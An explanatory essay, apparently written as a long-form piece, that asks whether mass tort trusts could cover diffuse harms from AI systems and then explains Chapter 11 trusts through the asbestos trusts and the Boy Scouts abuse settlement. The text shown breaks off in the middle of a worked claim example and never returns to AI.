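# Could mass tort trusts compensate diffuse harms from widely deployed AI systems?

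## How a mass tort trust works

A mass tort trust is a fund that takes over a company's injury claims and pays them by fixed rules. Most come out of a bankruptcy. Since the 1980s, courts in the United States have approved them for companies that had injured more people than they could pay, first for asbestos injuries and later for injuries from other products and conduct. AI developers, meaning companies that train AI models and release them or sell access to them, already face injury lawsuits, and any of them could in principle end up owing more than it has.

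A diffuse harm falls on many people, and each loss is small, late or hard to trace to one cause. A model that thousands of employers use to screen job applications could wrongly mark down the same kind of applicant at all of them. A chatbot's mistake about a tax deduction might cost each user forty dollars, which is too little to hire a lawyer over. A person who loses her savings to a cloned voice on the telephone will rarely learn which company's model produced it.

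Mass tort trusts operate mainly under United States law. The injury claims fall mostly under state law, and the bankruptcy falls under federal law.

### Too many claims, too little money

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money, such as careless driving or selling a defective ladder. The person suing usually has to show that the defendant's conduct or product caused the injury, and then a judge or jury decides what the injury is worth. A mass tort is many injury claims against one or a few defendants over the same product or conduct. Each claimant still has her own injury and proof.

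Suppose 1,000 people each have a valid claim worth $500,000 against a company that has $100 million. If they sue separately, the first 200 to collect take everything and the other 800 get nothing, though their injuries are just as bad. Who collects first depends on the backlog of the local court, how fast their lawyers work and, for diseases that develop slowly, the year symptoms appear. Dividing the money equally would give each person $100,000.

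Bankruptcy law exists in large part to stop this "race to the courthouse," as the dissenting justices put it in the Supreme Court's 2024 case on the opioid maker Purdue Pharma. Alexander (2024), who writes for defense lawyers in drug and device cases, thought the description matched what those lawyers see in practice.

### Chapter 11, step by step

Chapter 11 of United States bankruptcy law lets a company restructure its debts under a plan that creditors vote on and a court confirms. It works better for loans and unpaid invoices than for injury claims. The company usually chooses to file, and its managers normally stay in charge. *Sorting Bugs and Features of Mass Tort Bankruptcy*, a *Texas Law Review* article critical of current practice, points out that a company does not have to be strictly insolvent to file.

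The filing stops the lawsuits. According to the U.S. Courts' guide *Chapter 11*, an automatic stay immediately suspends judgments and collection on debts that arose before the filing. Someone whose trial against the company was due to start next week will generally have to wait. In exchange, she gets a place in a collective negotiation. The U.S. trustee, a Justice Department official who monitors bankruptcies, appoints a committee of creditors to bargain with the company. In a mass tort case, injured people have seats on that committee or a committee of their own. In *The Evolution of Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Distribution Plans*, McGovern (2006) draws on his work designing and running such funds. He writes that the members of an asbestos claimants' committee are for practical purposes the claimants' lawyers, and that the other parties tend to defer to them on how to divide the money.

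The court then sets a bar date, the deadline for filing claims in the bankruptcy. A supplier whose invoice the company accepts does not need to file. But the company usually disputes injury claims, and most have not yet been valued by a jury, so an injured person generally has to file a proof of claim with her evidence or risk losing both her vote and her payment.

Then the company proposes a plan. Only the company may do so for the first 120 days, and the judge can extend that period to 18 months. The plan sorts creditors into classes and sets out what each class will get. Injured people are ordinarily unsecured creditors, so a lender with collateral ranks ahead of them.

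A class of creditors accepts the plan if those in favor make up more than half of those voting and hold at least two-thirds of the dollar value of the claims voted. The dollar test is meant to protect people with the most at stake, but it often fails to do so in mass tort cases, where every injury claim is commonly counted as one dollar. For example, in a class where 900 people with claims of $10,000 vote yes and 100 people with claims of $1 million vote no, the yes side holds only about 8 percent of the real value, but the plan passes because counting each claim as one dollar raises that share to 90 percent. This practice spares the court from valuing thousands of injuries before the vote, but it also moves power toward lawyers who have signed up very large numbers of clients, however strong or weak those clients' claims are. That shift is one of the main complaints in *Sorting Bugs and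 Features of Mass Tort Bankruptcy*.

Even if a creditor is outvoted, the plan must give her at least what she would have received if the company had sold everything and closed. But nobody can make that comparison for a claim without a value.

If the judge finds the plan lawful, workable and in good faith, she confirms it, and it binds even those who voted against it. Confirmation also brings the discharge, which cancels the company's earlier debts and leaves creditors with what they are owed under the plan. A corporation that liquidates gets no discharge, but by then it has few assets left to pay claims. The discharge also doesn't cover the company's owners, managers or insurers. Plans used to protect them with a third-party release, a term that ends claims against people or companies that are not bankrupt. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled out such releases without the claimants' consent,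 except in asbestos cases. Congress had specifically provided for them in those cases, as the Congressional Research Service noted that year.

None of these steps works for future claimants, people who will be injured, or will learn of an injury, after the plan takes effect. They cannot meet a bar date or vote on the plan. But if they can still sue the company ten years later, lenders and buyers will hesitate to invest in it now, which also hurts people who already have claims.

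### The parts of a trust

Lawyers devised the trust to deal with this problem. Congress has written detailed rules only for asbestos trusts, in section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy courts then borrowed selectively from those rules for other mass torts, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Mass Tort Claimants' Bargain* (2024). The Delaware bankruptcy court alone has handled cases over opioids, sexual abuse, airbags and gas cans, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *Mass Tort Liability*. Asbestos trusts are the oldest and best documented, and they show the usual design.

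The company provides most of the trust's funding, which may include cash, its own shares, its rights under insurance policies or a promise of future payments. A 2010 report on the largest asbestos trusts by RAND, a research institute, found that payment over several years was more common than a single lump sum. Asbestos defendants and insurers helped to fund the report. Parent companies, owners and insurers may also contribute to a trust, typically in return for protection from lawsuits. The bankrupt company can also recover certain payments it made in the 90 days before filing, or in the year before if they went to insiders such as directors, and this money becomes available to creditors generally. Under the asbestos provision of the U.S. Code, the trust must also own a majority of the voting shares of the company, its parent or a subsidiary that is also in bankruptcy, or have the right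 to take them if specified events occur, which gives future claimants an interest in the company's survival.

In return for the money, the court issues a channeling injunction, an order that bars suits against the company and sends the claims to the trust. The order covers people whose injuries have not yet appeared. The trust then takes on the company's liabilities and its legal defenses.

The trust prices claims without trials by using a claims grid, a table in its rules that gives each type of injury a scheduled value and a standard of proof. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reviewed the rules of 52 trusts in *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) and described the usual path of a claim. A man with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, chest or abdomen, sends in his diagnosis and evidence that he worked around the company's product. Social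 Security records of his old jobs may help. If his papers meet the standard, the trust assigns his claim the scheduled value for mesothelioma, with no argument about fault. A claimant who thinks her case is worth more can ask for individual review, but only 2 to 3 percent of claims are handled this way. If she rejects the trust's offer, she can go to arbitration and eventually sue the trust. McGovern observed that most plans had made getting to a jury so slow and costly that claimants did not try.

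Scheduled values vary widely between trusts. For mesothelioma, RAND found values from $7,000 to $1.2 million, with a median of $126,000. They differ partly because the companies had settled mesothelioma cases for very different sums before they went bankrupt.

A grid works best where the injury itself is strong evidence of its cause. Mesothelioma is an example, because it is rare and almost always comes from asbestos. Lung cancer has other causes, especially smoking, and the later trusts ask for proof of long exposure at work and of an underlying asbestos disease for most lung cancer claims.

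One or more trustees run the trust. They invest its assets, hire staff to check claims, and pay claimants. A claimants' committee, which asbestos trusts call the trust advisory committee, represents people who have claims now. The court appoints a future claimants' representative to act for people who may bring claims later. Trustees generally need the consent of both before they change the rules or the rate of payment. GAO found that once a plan is confirmed, neither the bankruptcy court nor the U.S. trustee has a statutory duty to oversee how the trust is run, although the trusts file annual financial reports with the court.

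The committee and the representative both want the company to pay in as much as possible, but their interests differ on how the money is paid out. People who are ill today want large payments soon, while the representative has to hold money back for future claimants, whose number is unknown. One representative may not be able to do this fairly. *Sorting Bugs and Features of Mass Tort Bankruptcy* reviews at length the work of Elizabeth Gibson, a law professor who pointed out that some future claimants face death and others a mild impairment, and that the Supreme Court had objected to grouping such people together in class actions. She also thought it unsettled whether a court can give proper legal notice to people who do not know they are hurt. In 1997 a federal commission proposed treating future injuries as full claims, with votes, but Congress did not take up the proposal.

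### The payment percentage

Few trusts can pay the full scheduled value of every claim. They pay a share of it, the payment percentage, which they set so that money remains for later claimants:

payment percentage = trust assets ÷ present value of all expected claims, present and future

"Present value" means that a claim due in twenty years counts for less than the same claim due today, because the money for it can earn a return in the meantime. Among the trusts in RAND's study, the payment percentage ranged from 1.1 to 100, with a median of 25. Many trusts also reserve part of each year's money, sometimes 80 percent or more, for the most serious injuries, so that a large number of minor claims does not use it up.

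Only half of the formula is a matter of record. Trustees can look up what the trust owns, but they have to forecast what it will owe. Take a trust that opens with $500 million and expects claims with a present value of $2 billion. It pays 25 percent. By the time it has dealt with $1.2 billion of claims at that rate, it has spent $300 million. Now the trustees learn that the true total is $4 billion. They have $200 million left for $2.8 billion of claims, or about 7 percent. (For simplicity the example puts every sum in present value and ignores running costs.)

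| | Value of claims | Money for them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast on opening | $2 billion | $500 million | 25% |
| Claims paid before the correction | $1.2 billion | $300 million | 25% |
| Claims still to pay | $2.8 billion | $200 million | about 7% |
| All claims, had the forecast been right | $4 billion | $500 million | 12.5% |

On a $100,000 claim, an early claimant receives $25,000 and a late claimant with the same injury receives about $7,100. With a correct forecast, each would have received $12,500. An error this large is plausible, since the planners of the first asbestos trust made a larger one.

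Trustees periodically revisit the forecast and raise or lower the percentage. Setting it too low is easier to correct than setting it too high, because a trust can send a supplement to people it has already paid but has little practical hope of getting money back from them. Later claimants therefore bear the whole loss when the percentage starts too high. This is a reason to start low, but sick claimants can fairly object that mesothelioma typically kills within a year or two of diagnosis, so a supplement that arrives in year five goes to their heirs.

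## The asbestos trusts

The first asbestos trust opened in November 1988 and took over the injury claims against the Johns-Manville Corporation, once the largest asbestos company in the world. It had instructions to pay every claim in full, and by 1990 it had nearly run out of money it could spend. Lawyers and judges restructured it over the next five years. In 1994, before they had finished, Congress wrote much of the design into law for other asbestos companies.

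### Johns-Manville

Manville sold more than 600 asbestos products, such as boiler insulation, felt blankets and cement, mostly to industry. Asbestos resists heat, but workers who cut and fitted it breathed in fibers that can cause cancer or scar the lungs decades later. They began suing in the 1960s. By 1982 Manville faced more than 16,500 lawsuits, and over 400 new ones arrived every month.

Manville was still solvent when it filed for Chapter 11 in August 1982. *Resolving Asbestos Claims* (Smith 1990), by the trust's first executive director, gives the explanation for the filing that most people at Manville accepted. The company had estimated that tens of thousands more workers would sue, at a cost of billions of dollars. Its auditors then decided that the liability, about $2 billion, belonged on the balance sheet, which would have given lenders the right to demand early repayment. The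 filing froze the lawsuits while the parties negotiated for four years, and appeals took nearly two more.

RAND puts the estimated value of the trust's assets at $2.5 billion, but the trust could not freely sell its Manville shares and would not receive most of the other money for years. The Los Angeles Times, in *The Nation* (1988), listed $615 million from Manville's insurers, $200 million in cash and a note, 24 yearly payments of $75 million starting in 1991, up to 20 percent of the company's earnings, and 24 million new shares. Those shares were half of Manville's common stock, and the trust could raise its holding to 80 percent by converting preferred stock. The injured workers' trust was therefore the company's main owner and, through two bonds, its largest creditor.

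Planners had expected 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's whole life. More than 100,000 arrived within twelve months, according to Lederer (2005), *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*, Senate testimony by the trust's chief financial officer. The plan required the trust to pay claims in full, in the order people filed them, and to preserve money for future claimants, but it included no mechanism for holding any back. Claimants could also sue 120 days after filing, and a case with a trial date moved up the queue. The trust could not make that many offers in 120 days, so claimants sued to move up, and legal costs rose.

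In its first year, the trust paid more than $600 million to people who had sued before the bankruptcy. Many critics thought this was too much, too soon. Smith defends the payments, arguing that the plan called for full payment, that many of these people were acutely ill, and that they had waited six to twelve years. Those are good reasons, but the payments used about a quarter of the trust's estimated value and went to fewer than 15,000 people. The trust has since paid more than a million people, according to Motley Rice's *Johns Manville & Asbestos*. Motley Rice is a plaintiffs' law firm with an advisory position at the trust.

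Early in 1990 the trust announced that it would pay 40 percent of each settlement at once and the rest over five years. The announcement finally drew the courts' attention, and Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, took charge of the restructuring. His *Memorandum on Stays* dealt with a federal court's power to halt suits in every other court, so that the first people to win judgments could not drain the fund. From 1990 to 1995 the trust paid almost nobody except people in extreme medical or financial need. An appeals court threw out a first version of the settlement in 1992 because it had put claimants with opposing interests into a single class. The final version, considered in *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (United States District Court, E. and S.D. New York, 1995), replaced full payment with 10 percent of each claim's scheduled value. It also gave priority to the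 most seriously ill and gave the future claimants' representative a continuing role in running the trust.

The rate has changed several times since then. The last column below is the scheduled value multiplied by the percentage, not adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Payment percentage | Scheduled value for mesothelioma | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1990 | 100% | None (case-by-case settlement) | Full settlement |
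| 1995–2001 | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 2001–2002 | 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| From late 2002 | 5% | $350,000 | $17,500 |
| 2008–2012 | 7.5% | $350,000 | $26,250 |
| Now | 5.1% | $350,000 | $17,850 |

The percentage alone can be misleading. It halved in 2001, but a mesothelioma patient who filed in 2004 received nearly as much as one who filed in 1999, because the 2002 rules raised the value of that disease. People with other injuries did worse. For example, the 1995 rules set a scheduled value of $60,000 for the claim of a man with lung cancer, long exposure and no other asbestos disease. The 2002 rules required individual review of his claim. The average award under that review was $40,000, of which the trust paid 5 percent.

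The shares proved valuable. Berkshire Hathaway bought the company in 2001, when the trust owned about three-quarters of the stock. By September 2005 the trust had paid $3.4 billion in claims and still had $1.7 billion. The total of $5.1 billion was more than double the $2.2 billion that Lederer gives as its original funding. That growth came far too late for people who filed in 1990. In 2024 the trust settled 13,572 claims for about $49.5 million, or roughly $3,650 each, and it had about $558 million left late that year.

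### What section 524(g) requires

Congress added section 524(g) to the Bankruptcy Code in 1994. A company must meet its conditions to get a channeling injunction.

The provision covers only asbestos, so a company whose customers are suing over a drug or a car part cannot use it. To use it, a company must already be a defendant in asbestos suits when it files for bankruptcy. The judge must also find that the company is likely to face substantial future demands, that nobody can determine their number or timing, and that letting people pursue them outside the plan would threaten equal treatment of claimants.

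At least 75 percent of the claimants who vote must accept the plan, compared with just over half in an ordinary Chapter 11 case. The usual test of two-thirds by value also applies. These rules strongly protect claimants as a group but do less for the sickest. RAND found that 86 percent of the claims paid in 2007 and 2008 by ten trusts that published the figures were for injuries other than cancer. If voters divided in the same way, the plan could reach 75 percent without any votes from cancer patients. The test by value is a weak check where a court counts every claim as one dollar for voting.

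Future claimants have no vote, because the law classes what they hold as "demands" rather than claims. Instead, the court must appoint a future claimants' representative for the injunction to bind them. The court must also find that protecting each owner, insurer or other third party is fair to future claimants, given what that party pays into the trust.

The company has to fund the trust at least partly with its own securities and an obligation to make future payments. The trust's right to a majority of the voting shares gives future claimants a stake in the company's success, though in practice often only briefly. Scarcella and Kelso (2013), in *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts*, found that trusts sell most of their shares in the company after the bankruptcy ends and keep most of their money in bonds and similar investments. This is sensible because a trust that keeps all its money in one company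 can lose it all at once.

Finally, the plan must give "reasonable assurance" that the trust will value and pay similar present and future claims in substantially the same manner. The judge makes this finding only once, at the start, using the forecasts available then, so a trust that later has to cut its payment rate has not broken the law.

### How large the system became

There were 16 asbestos trusts in 2000 and 60 in 2011, according to GAO, and through 2010 they had paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion. Most workers handled products from several companies and can claim from several trusts, so fewer people were paid than there were claims. The public data don't show how many, because they don't link one person's payments across trusts.

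The 60 trusts began with about $37 billion in total. Scarcella and Kelso, consultants to asbestos defendants and insurers, added up the trusts' annual reports and found about $18 billion left at the end of 2012, with another $11 billion to $12 billion expected from bankruptcies still in court. Newer totals are much less reliable. In *Asbestos Trust Funds*, the plaintiffs' firm Simmons Hanly Conroy estimated in June 2026 that $30 billion remained in trusts from over 60 companies. But Shelley, Cohn and Arnold (2008) already gave a figure of more than $30 billion, so the estimate may repeat an old number. For it to be right, investment returns and new funding would also need to have kept up with more than a decade of payments, which is possible, though the trusts paid out $1.25 billion in 2012 alone.

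Trusts are cheap to run compared with lawsuits. RAND found that about 95 percent of what the largest trusts spent in 2008 went to claimants, compared with 69 percent of what defendants and insurers had spent on asbestos suits through 2002. Both figures are before claimants pay their own lawyers, who typically take around 25 percent. The trust figure also leaves out the cost of the bankruptcy, which can be very high after years of negotiation.

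### Forecasts that missed

The Manville Trust has the longest record of forecasts, and Lederer went through it for the Senate:

| Year of forecast | Claims expected | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 45,000 (range 30,000 to 120,000) | 1982–2009 |
| 1986 | 83,000 to 100,000 | Life of the trust |
| 1993 | 302,000 | Up to 2049 |
| 1997 | 550,000 | Future claims |
| 2001 | 1,422,000 (range 748,000 to 2,685,000) | 2001–2049 |
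| 2005 | 900,000 (range 600,000 to 1,500,000) | 2005–2054 |

The trust had received 817,264 claims by September 2009.

The epidemiologist Alexander Walker's 1983 forecast was not far off about cancer. He also warned that the total could pass 600,000 if many people with only slight changes on an X-ray filed claims. That is roughly what happened. Plaintiffs' law firms organized mass screenings of workers, and about 573,000 people filed non-cancer claims over the period he had covered. The planners had his higher figure, which was close to the right one, but treated it as too extreme to plan for.

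Walker and his successors could estimate how many people would get sick, but a trust must forecast how many will file, which depends partly on its own rules. Non-cancer filings rose steeply when the 1995 rules made claiming easier. They slowed while the trust audited X-rays, rose again after it settled a lawsuit over the audits, and fell sharply once the stricter 2002 rules took full effect. Cancer filings jumped in 2003, just before the deadline to file under the old rules. A forecaster in 1995 would have had to predict the trust's future policies as well as the diseases.

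Lederer was openly skeptical of forecasts but saw no alternative, because without one a trust could not safely pay anybody while they were alive. The usual defense of the system is that trustees don't need a correct forecast if they keep revising it. They do revise it, in both directions. One trust for the insulation contractor J.T. Thorpe began by paying 18.5 percent and was paying 57 percent by the end of 2009. The trust for T H Agriculture & Nutrition began at 100 percent in 2009 and was down to 30 percent two years later. *Three Asbestos Trusts Bump Up Payment Percentages* (Strand, 2023) reported increases at three trusts, the largest from 51.8 to 58.6 percent. In June 2023, the Celotex Asbestos Trust set its rate at 7 percent, down from 9.4 percent in 2012.

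The trust for Maremont, a maker of car parts, said in an April 2026 notice that it was reviewing its payment percentage, then 28.4 percent. At that rate, a claim valued at $100,000 pays $28,400. If the trustees lowered the rate to 20 percent, a person with the same claim would receive $8,400 less because she filed after the change.

Revision limits the damage from a bad forecast, but by the time trustees notice the error, they have already overpaid some claimants. Scarcella and Kelso tracked the total a mesothelioma patient could collect by qualifying for all eight payments offered by six large trusts. It fell 39 percent, from $437,000 at the end of 2008 to $265,000 at the end of 2012.

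### Who guards future claimants

That drop is some evidence that trusts favor people who are already ill, though an honest forecast that turns out too low would have the same effect. The incentives also favor people who can file early. Trusts often top up old payments after a raise but do not take money back after a cut, so a lawyer loses nothing by filing early and may lose a great deal by waiting.

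The representative is supposed to oppose this, but the Manville case shows how hard that is. Future claimants had a court-appointed representative in those negotiations, and the plan still promised full payment to whoever claimed first. Modern representatives have more power because trustees need their consent to change the percentage. The way they are appointed is still a weakness, because the company usually proposes a candidate and its main interest is in a plan that present claimants will vote for.

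The problem is worse when the company and the claimants' lawyers agree on a plan before bankruptcy, because the court appoints a representative only after the company files. Combustion Engineering, a boiler maker, negotiated such a plan. Before filing, the company paid many existing claimants most of what it owed them but left each with a small unpaid remainder, which entitled them to vote on how the company would treat everyone else. In 2004 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order confirming the plan.

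In 2022, in the bankruptcy of the talc supplier Imerys, the same court held that the representative must be independent of the company and the other parties and must have undivided loyalty to future claimants. It still upheld the appointment of a lawyer whose firm was representing some of the company's insurers in another case. The standard is good, but a court can apply it only if someone objects, and future claimants cannot object.

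The same people also serve at multiple trusts. At 26 large trusts, RAND identified 255 positions for trustees, committee members, representatives and their lawyers, held by 122 people. One plaintiffs' firm held positions at 15 of the 26 trusts. Lawyers on the trusts' committees help set the rules under which their own clients claim, and some of these lawyers represent large numbers of people with mild injuries.

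The practical case for using insiders is that the work is specialized and that a firm that will have clients at a trust for decades has reason to keep it solvent. At Manville, the claimants' lawyers accepted the 2002 rules, which cut the value of most claims and raised the value of mesothelioma claims. Still, the division of money between severe and mild injuries looks like a bargain between groups of lawyers. In 2012, large trusts reserved an average of about 27 percent of each year's payments for milder injuries. Only about 18 percent of payments since 2009 had gone to people without cancer, so Scarcella and Kelso suggested that many trusts could move money to sicker claimants.

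### Garlock and the fight over disclosure

A man who worked in a shipyard may have breathed asbestos from twenty companies' products. If fifteen of those companies are bankrupt, he can claim from fifteen trusts and sue the other five companies. In many states the jury divides the blame among everyone responsible, so the five solvent companies want it to hear about his exposure to the bankrupt companies' products. His lawyer would rather the jury focus on the solvent companies, which can still pay a verdict.

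Garlock Sealing Technologies, which made gaskets containing asbestos, filed for bankruptcy in 2010. The court had to estimate what Garlock owed to present and future mesothelioma claimants. The claimants' lawyers argued for $1 billion or more, based on what Garlock had paid to settle earlier cases. Garlock argued for $125 million, saying plaintiffs had inflated those settlements by hiding evidence. Judge George Hodges let Garlock investigate 15 old cases in full. He found that in every case the plaintiffs or their lawyers had withheld evidence of exposure to other companies' products. On average, the plaintiffs had disclosed exposure to about two bankrupt companies' products, but they filed claims with about 19 trusts after settling with Garlock. In January 2014, Hodges estimated Garlock's liability at $125 million.

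The record is damaging, but it does not establish how common the practice was. Garlock had settled thousands of cases, and Hodges acknowledged that the 15 were not a random sample. A trust claim also requires less proof than a lawsuit. Bates White, a consulting firm that works for the defense, reviewed trust rules and found that for mesothelioma even minimal exposure is often enough if a work history and a co-worker's testimony support it. So a man can truthfully tell a trust that he was sometimes near its product and tell a jury that he handled Garlock's gaskets every day. The lower standard does not excuse denying an exposure under oath. Plaintiffs' lawyers and trusts also told GAO that defendants can already get the claim files by subpoena. Garlock later agreed to a plan worth about $480 million, nearly four times the judge's estimate, to end the case.

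The Garlock ruling encouraged states to pass trust disclosure laws, which began with Ohio's in 2012. More than a dozen states now require plaintiffs to disclose their trust claims before trial, and many also require them to file those claims first. Some courts have their own disclosure rules. The *2026 Schedule PCCP Asbestos Litigation* of the Philadelphia Court of Common Pleas requires plaintiffs to turn over their trust filings 180 days before trial. Congress has not acted, although Behrens (2016), a lawyer who mainly represents corporate defendants, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a report on delayed and undisclosed trust claims. Laws that only require disclosure seem to me a fair response to Garlock. It is harder to defend delaying a trial until a plaintiff with a year to live has filed with every possible trust.

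In *Truck Insurance Exchange v. Kaiser Gypsum* (2024), an insurer sought the same kind of disclosure. The plan for Kaiser Gypsum, which made building products, sent uninsured claims to a trust and left insured claims in the courts. Only claimants to the trust had to disclose their other claims. Truck had to defend the court suits and pay up to $500,000 on each, and it objected that the plan exposed it to fraud. The lower courts held that Truck had no right to object, because the plan did not change its obligations under the policy. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an insurer with financial responsibility for the claims may object to the plan, but it did not decide whether Truck's objection had merit. Insurers can now challenge weak claims that the company and the claimants' lawyers would both prefer not to contest, but they can also use objections to delay payment. The Kaiser Gypsum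 trust is small. It settled 91 claims for $248,400 in 2024, according to *Kaiser/Hanson Permanente Trust Reports 91 Asbestos Claims Settled In 2024* (Mealey's, 2025).

In the latest dispute, Johnson & Johnson, Dow Chemical and other frequent defendants sued in Delaware to stop several trusts from deleting past claims data. In October 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the case go ahead, reasoning that without the data the companies could plausibly lose more cases and pay more to settle. The trusts answered that the companies wanted an indefinite hold on the private files of more than 1.1 million victims (Rutz, *Asbestos Trusts Fight Data Preservation Suit In Delaware*, 2026). The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in July 2026. Justice Traynor wrote that the companies had no present right to obtain the information they wanted the trusts to keep. The court refused to reconsider in August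 (Mealey's, *Delaware Supreme Court Won't Reconsider Asbestos Trust Document Ruling*, 2026), so the trusts may destroy older data under their own policies.

### Why asbestos suited a trust

Even with these failures, asbestos claims suited trusts unusually well. A mesothelioma diagnosis largely establishes that asbestos was the cause. Beyond the diagnosis, the trusts typically require only a ten-year gap between first exposure and diagnosis and some evidence of contact with the company's product.

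That evidence often exists because Manville and similar companies sold mainly to industry, so the people most exposed worked in identifiable trades such as shipbuilding, insulation and oil refining. An insulator may not remember which brand he installed in 1962, but employment records can show that he worked at a particular shipyard, and co-workers can testify about the products they used. Someone exposed to asbestos only through products at home would find it much harder to prove that exposure.

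Cancer risk rises with the amount of asbestos a person has breathed, so epidemiologists could also estimate the number of cancer cases each year from how many people had worked in each trade and for how long. American use of asbestos peaked in 1973 and then fell for three decades, so most of the people who would ever become ill had already been exposed when the trusts opened. GAO reported that new mesothelioma cases peaked at about 2,500 a year in the early 2000s.

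Forecasters still needed years of claims data to forecast cancer claims fairly accurately. Actual cancer claims at the Manville Trust were 77 percent above the 1993 forecast and 40 percent above the 1997 forecast, but within 8 percent of the 2001 forecast over that forecast's first five years. Forecasters had no comparable accepted model for non-cancer claims, so they multiplied expected cancers by the recent ratio of non-cancer to cancer claims. That ratio kept changing with the law, the screening campaigns and the trust's own rules. Actual non-cancer claims were 163 percent above the 1993 forecast.

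## The Boy Scouts settlement trust

Most claimants to the Boy Scouts settlement trust are middle-aged or elderly men describing sexual abuse from decades ago, often with no witness or record. They have nothing comparable to a mesothelioma diagnosis to prove their case. The trust opened in April 2023 with commitments of $2.46 billion, and it has to value nearly every claim individually. *'Re-victimizing these 82,000 scouts'* (LaGrone, 2026) reported that survivors were receiving less than 5 percent of the value of their claims.

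### From 275 lawsuits to 82,000 claims

Many men abused as scouts had long ago run out of time to sue under state law. Before 2020, several states reopened expired claims of child sexual abuse, and lawsuits against the Boy Scouts of America (now Scouting America) increased. The organization filed for Chapter 11 in February 2020. It faced 275 lawsuits at the time, as the Associated Press reported in *Closing Arguments Begin in Boy Scouts Bankruptcy Case* (2022), and expected at least 1,700 claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boy Scout Settlement Delays Extend ‘Nightmare’ for Abuse Victims*. By the filing deadline that November, about 82,000 people had filed claims.

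The deadline accounts for much of the growth. Outside bankruptcy, a man who is not ready to talk about what happened can wait as long as his state allows, and once that time limit has passed, he has little reason to call a lawyer. The bankruptcy deadline gave people in both situations a reason to act within months. Those still within their state's limit would lose their claims against the national organization if they waited, and those past it could seek a share of a fund even though a state court would probably have dismissed their lawsuits. Filing a claim was also far easier than suing, because it took only a form.

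Law firms spread the news with what Bloomberg Law calls an aggressive blitz of advertising. A small group of firms, the Coalition of Abused Scouts for Justice, came to represent most of the claimants and negotiated the largest insurance settlements. Joy, Wood and Reeves (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Joy Claimants and Garrison Claimants*, put some firms' client lists at 6,000 to 10,000 or more. Writing for about 1,000 former scouts who wanted the Supreme Court to void the plan, they argue that firms that borrow heavily to sign up clients will prefer a quick settlement to a good one. The brief describes these loans mostly in general terms. But lawyers have this incentive even without loans, because a lawyer who takes 30 to 40 percent of each payment can earn as much from thousands of small payments as from a few large ones, with much less work on each case.

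Insurers suspected that many of the new claims were weak or false, and the evidence is mixed. Roughly 20,000 claimants never sought payment from the trust, which required most of them to complete a detailed questionnaire under oath. Some may have had no real claim, but others may have died or been unable to face the questions. By late June 2025, the trust had rejected only 519 of the claims it had reviewed. That number is low partly because the standard of proof is low. A claimant has to show that his account is more likely true than not, and he can identify his abuser by a physical description and the name of the troop.

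### Where the money came from

Insurers that settled put in about $1.65 billion, or two-thirds of the fund. Hartford and Chubb paid about $1.5 billion of that to buy back the liability policies they had sold to the Boy Scouts. The remaining $800 million or so came mostly from the local councils, the separate organizations that run scouting in each area, with smaller amounts from the national organization and United Methodist groups. Some of it was property, including a Norman Rockwell painting that the trustee, a retired bankruptcy judge named Barbara Houser, sold for more than $1 million.

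Thousands of churches, schools and clubs had also sponsored troops, and many had their own insurance. *Judge begins key hearing on Boy Scouts bankruptcy plan* describes an earlier version of the plan, which offered sponsors two options. A sponsor could get full protection from lawsuits in exchange for its insurance rights and a significant cash payment, or limited protection in exchange for only its rights to insurance after 1975. Under the final plan, a sponsor that did not object is protected if any of the abuse took place in 1976 or later. The U.S. trustee thought the plan shielded too many groups and individuals, according to Claims Journal (2022). Joy and colleagues say that none of these protected bodies, including the local councils, paid a meaningful amount.

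The trust also received the right to collect from about 90 insurers that had refused to settle. The bankruptcy court valued this right at $4.2 billion or more, according to White & Case's *Supreme Court denies petition for certiorari* (2026), a press release from the Boy Scouts' lawyers. So far the trust has had trouble collecting. Houser sued dozens of these insurers in July 2023 (Casady, 2023, *Ret. Bankruptcy Judge Sues Boy Scout Insurers in $2.4B Settlement Fight*). From September 2024 through May 2025 she billed them $6.99 billion and received nothing, according to Insurance Business' *Non-settling insurers billed billions in Boy Scouts abuse settlement fund*. Affiliates of the insurer Allianz replied that her demands were arbitrary and inconsistent.

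### How the trust scores a claim

The quickest way to get paid is to accept a flat $3,500. Under the Boy Scouts of America's *Trust Distribution Procedures for Abuse Claims*, a claimant who has signed his claim under penalty of perjury can take this money without further review if he gives up all his other rights, and about 6,000 people did so.

Most of the others chose the claims grid, which has six tiers:

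| Tier | Abuse by an adult | Base value | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penetration | $600,000 | $2,700,000 |
| 2 | Oral contact | $450,000 | $2,025,000 |
| 3 | Masturbation | $300,000 | $1,350,000 |
| 4 | Touching, unclothed | $150,000 | $675,000 |
| 5 | Touching, clothed | $75,000 | $337,500 |
| 6 | No touching | $3,500 | $8,500 |

When the abuser was another young person, the same act generally ranks one tier lower.

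The trust can multiply a claim's base value by up to 1.5 for circumstances such as violence or repeated abuse, by up to 1.5 for the effect on the victim's life, and by up to 2 for the abuser's history. The full doubling requires at least ten other accusers, or evidence that the organization knew or should have known of the danger. In each of the top five tiers, the maximum value is 4.5 times the base value, which a claim reaches when all three factors are at their limits.

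Other factors lower the value. The trust takes off up to 60 percent if the abuser was a relative and up to 50 percent if the victim knew the abuser through a church or school. It can take off a third for the share of liability that belongs to a sponsor the plan does not protect. The largest reduction, up to 99 percent, is for claims filed too late under state law. According to Bloomberg Law, a rape claim worth at least $600,000 in New York or California could be worth as little as $33,000 in Kansas or Oklahoma. These amounts roughly match what victims could have won in court in each state, but they differ for the same injury.

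The Scouting Settlement Trust's *Calculation Explanation Booklet* (2024) works through a fictional claim from Oregon. The last row below adds the first payment, at the trust's initial rate of 1.5 percent.

| Step | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base value, tier 3 | | $300,000 |
| Duration, frequency and coercion | 1.40 | $420,000 |
| Organization knew or should have known | 2.00 | $840,000 |
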